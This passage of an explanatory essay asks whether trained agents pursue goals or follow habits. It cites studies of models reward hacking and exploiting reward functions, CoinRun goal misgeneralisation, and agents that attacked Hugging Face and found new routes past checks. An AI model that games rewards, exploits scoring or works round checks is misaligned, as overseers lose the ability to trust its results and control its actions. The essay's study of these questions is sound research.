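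Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite of inoculation, telling their models partway through training that reward hacking was terrible and forbidden. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and results on the misalignment tests barely changed. The models never mentioned the instruction in the transcripts the researchers read, so they may have learned to ignore it rather than defy it.

### Objectives or habits

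Researchers disagree about whether such agents have objectives or only a collection of habits. Yudelson and Ivanov favour habits, reasoning that a model with a general drive for reward should cheat more wherever it can gain by it. In their models, cheating increased mainly on coding tasks and where the scoring was obvious. In a maze task, the models could have found the reward function in a file and exploited it, but they rarely looked, though they did exploit it when they found it.

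A model that searches weakly may still have an aim. Yudelson and Ivanov slightly penalised long responses during training, which may have taught the models to stop searching early. A model can also be bad at finding what it is aiming for.

Some models seem to learn how to cheat without becoming more inclined to do it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on some exploits and testing them on others. GPT-OSS models cheated more on the new exploits whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models showed an increase only when asked.

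Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict the agent's choices in pairs they had held back. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. Such consistency is some evidence of an objective, but an agent with a simple habit of turning towards crosses would also choose consistently.

Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They compare how probable its path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable the path would be if it were following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location was almost certainly pursuing a goal by this measure. An agent that got stuck after its starting point changed had only a 7% probability of pursuing one. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

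Different parts of even a small agent may learn different objectives. In CoinRun, the network that PPO uses to predict returns gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When researchers made that wall passable, the policy ran straight through it all 114 times the agent reached it. The policy had learned to move right, not to reach the positions that the other network valued most.

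A better test for larger agents would disable the usual way of reaching a goal while leaving another way open. If its usual command stops working, a factory defender that pursues restored hosts should find another way to restore them, while one that only has a habit should keep issuing the command or do nothing useful. Varying the outcome as well, for example by letting the defender keep the controllers running without restoring anything, would show which goal it pursues.

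The agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to passing the first part of this test. They found new routes when their usual ones failed and worked together to get past a check that didn't exist, which is hard to explain as a fixed set of learned tricks. But their goal may have been to complete the task, to appear to have completed it, or to get a high score. One way to tell these goals apart, based on Turner's definition, is to give such a model a choice between doing a task that no one will score and getting a high score without doing a task.
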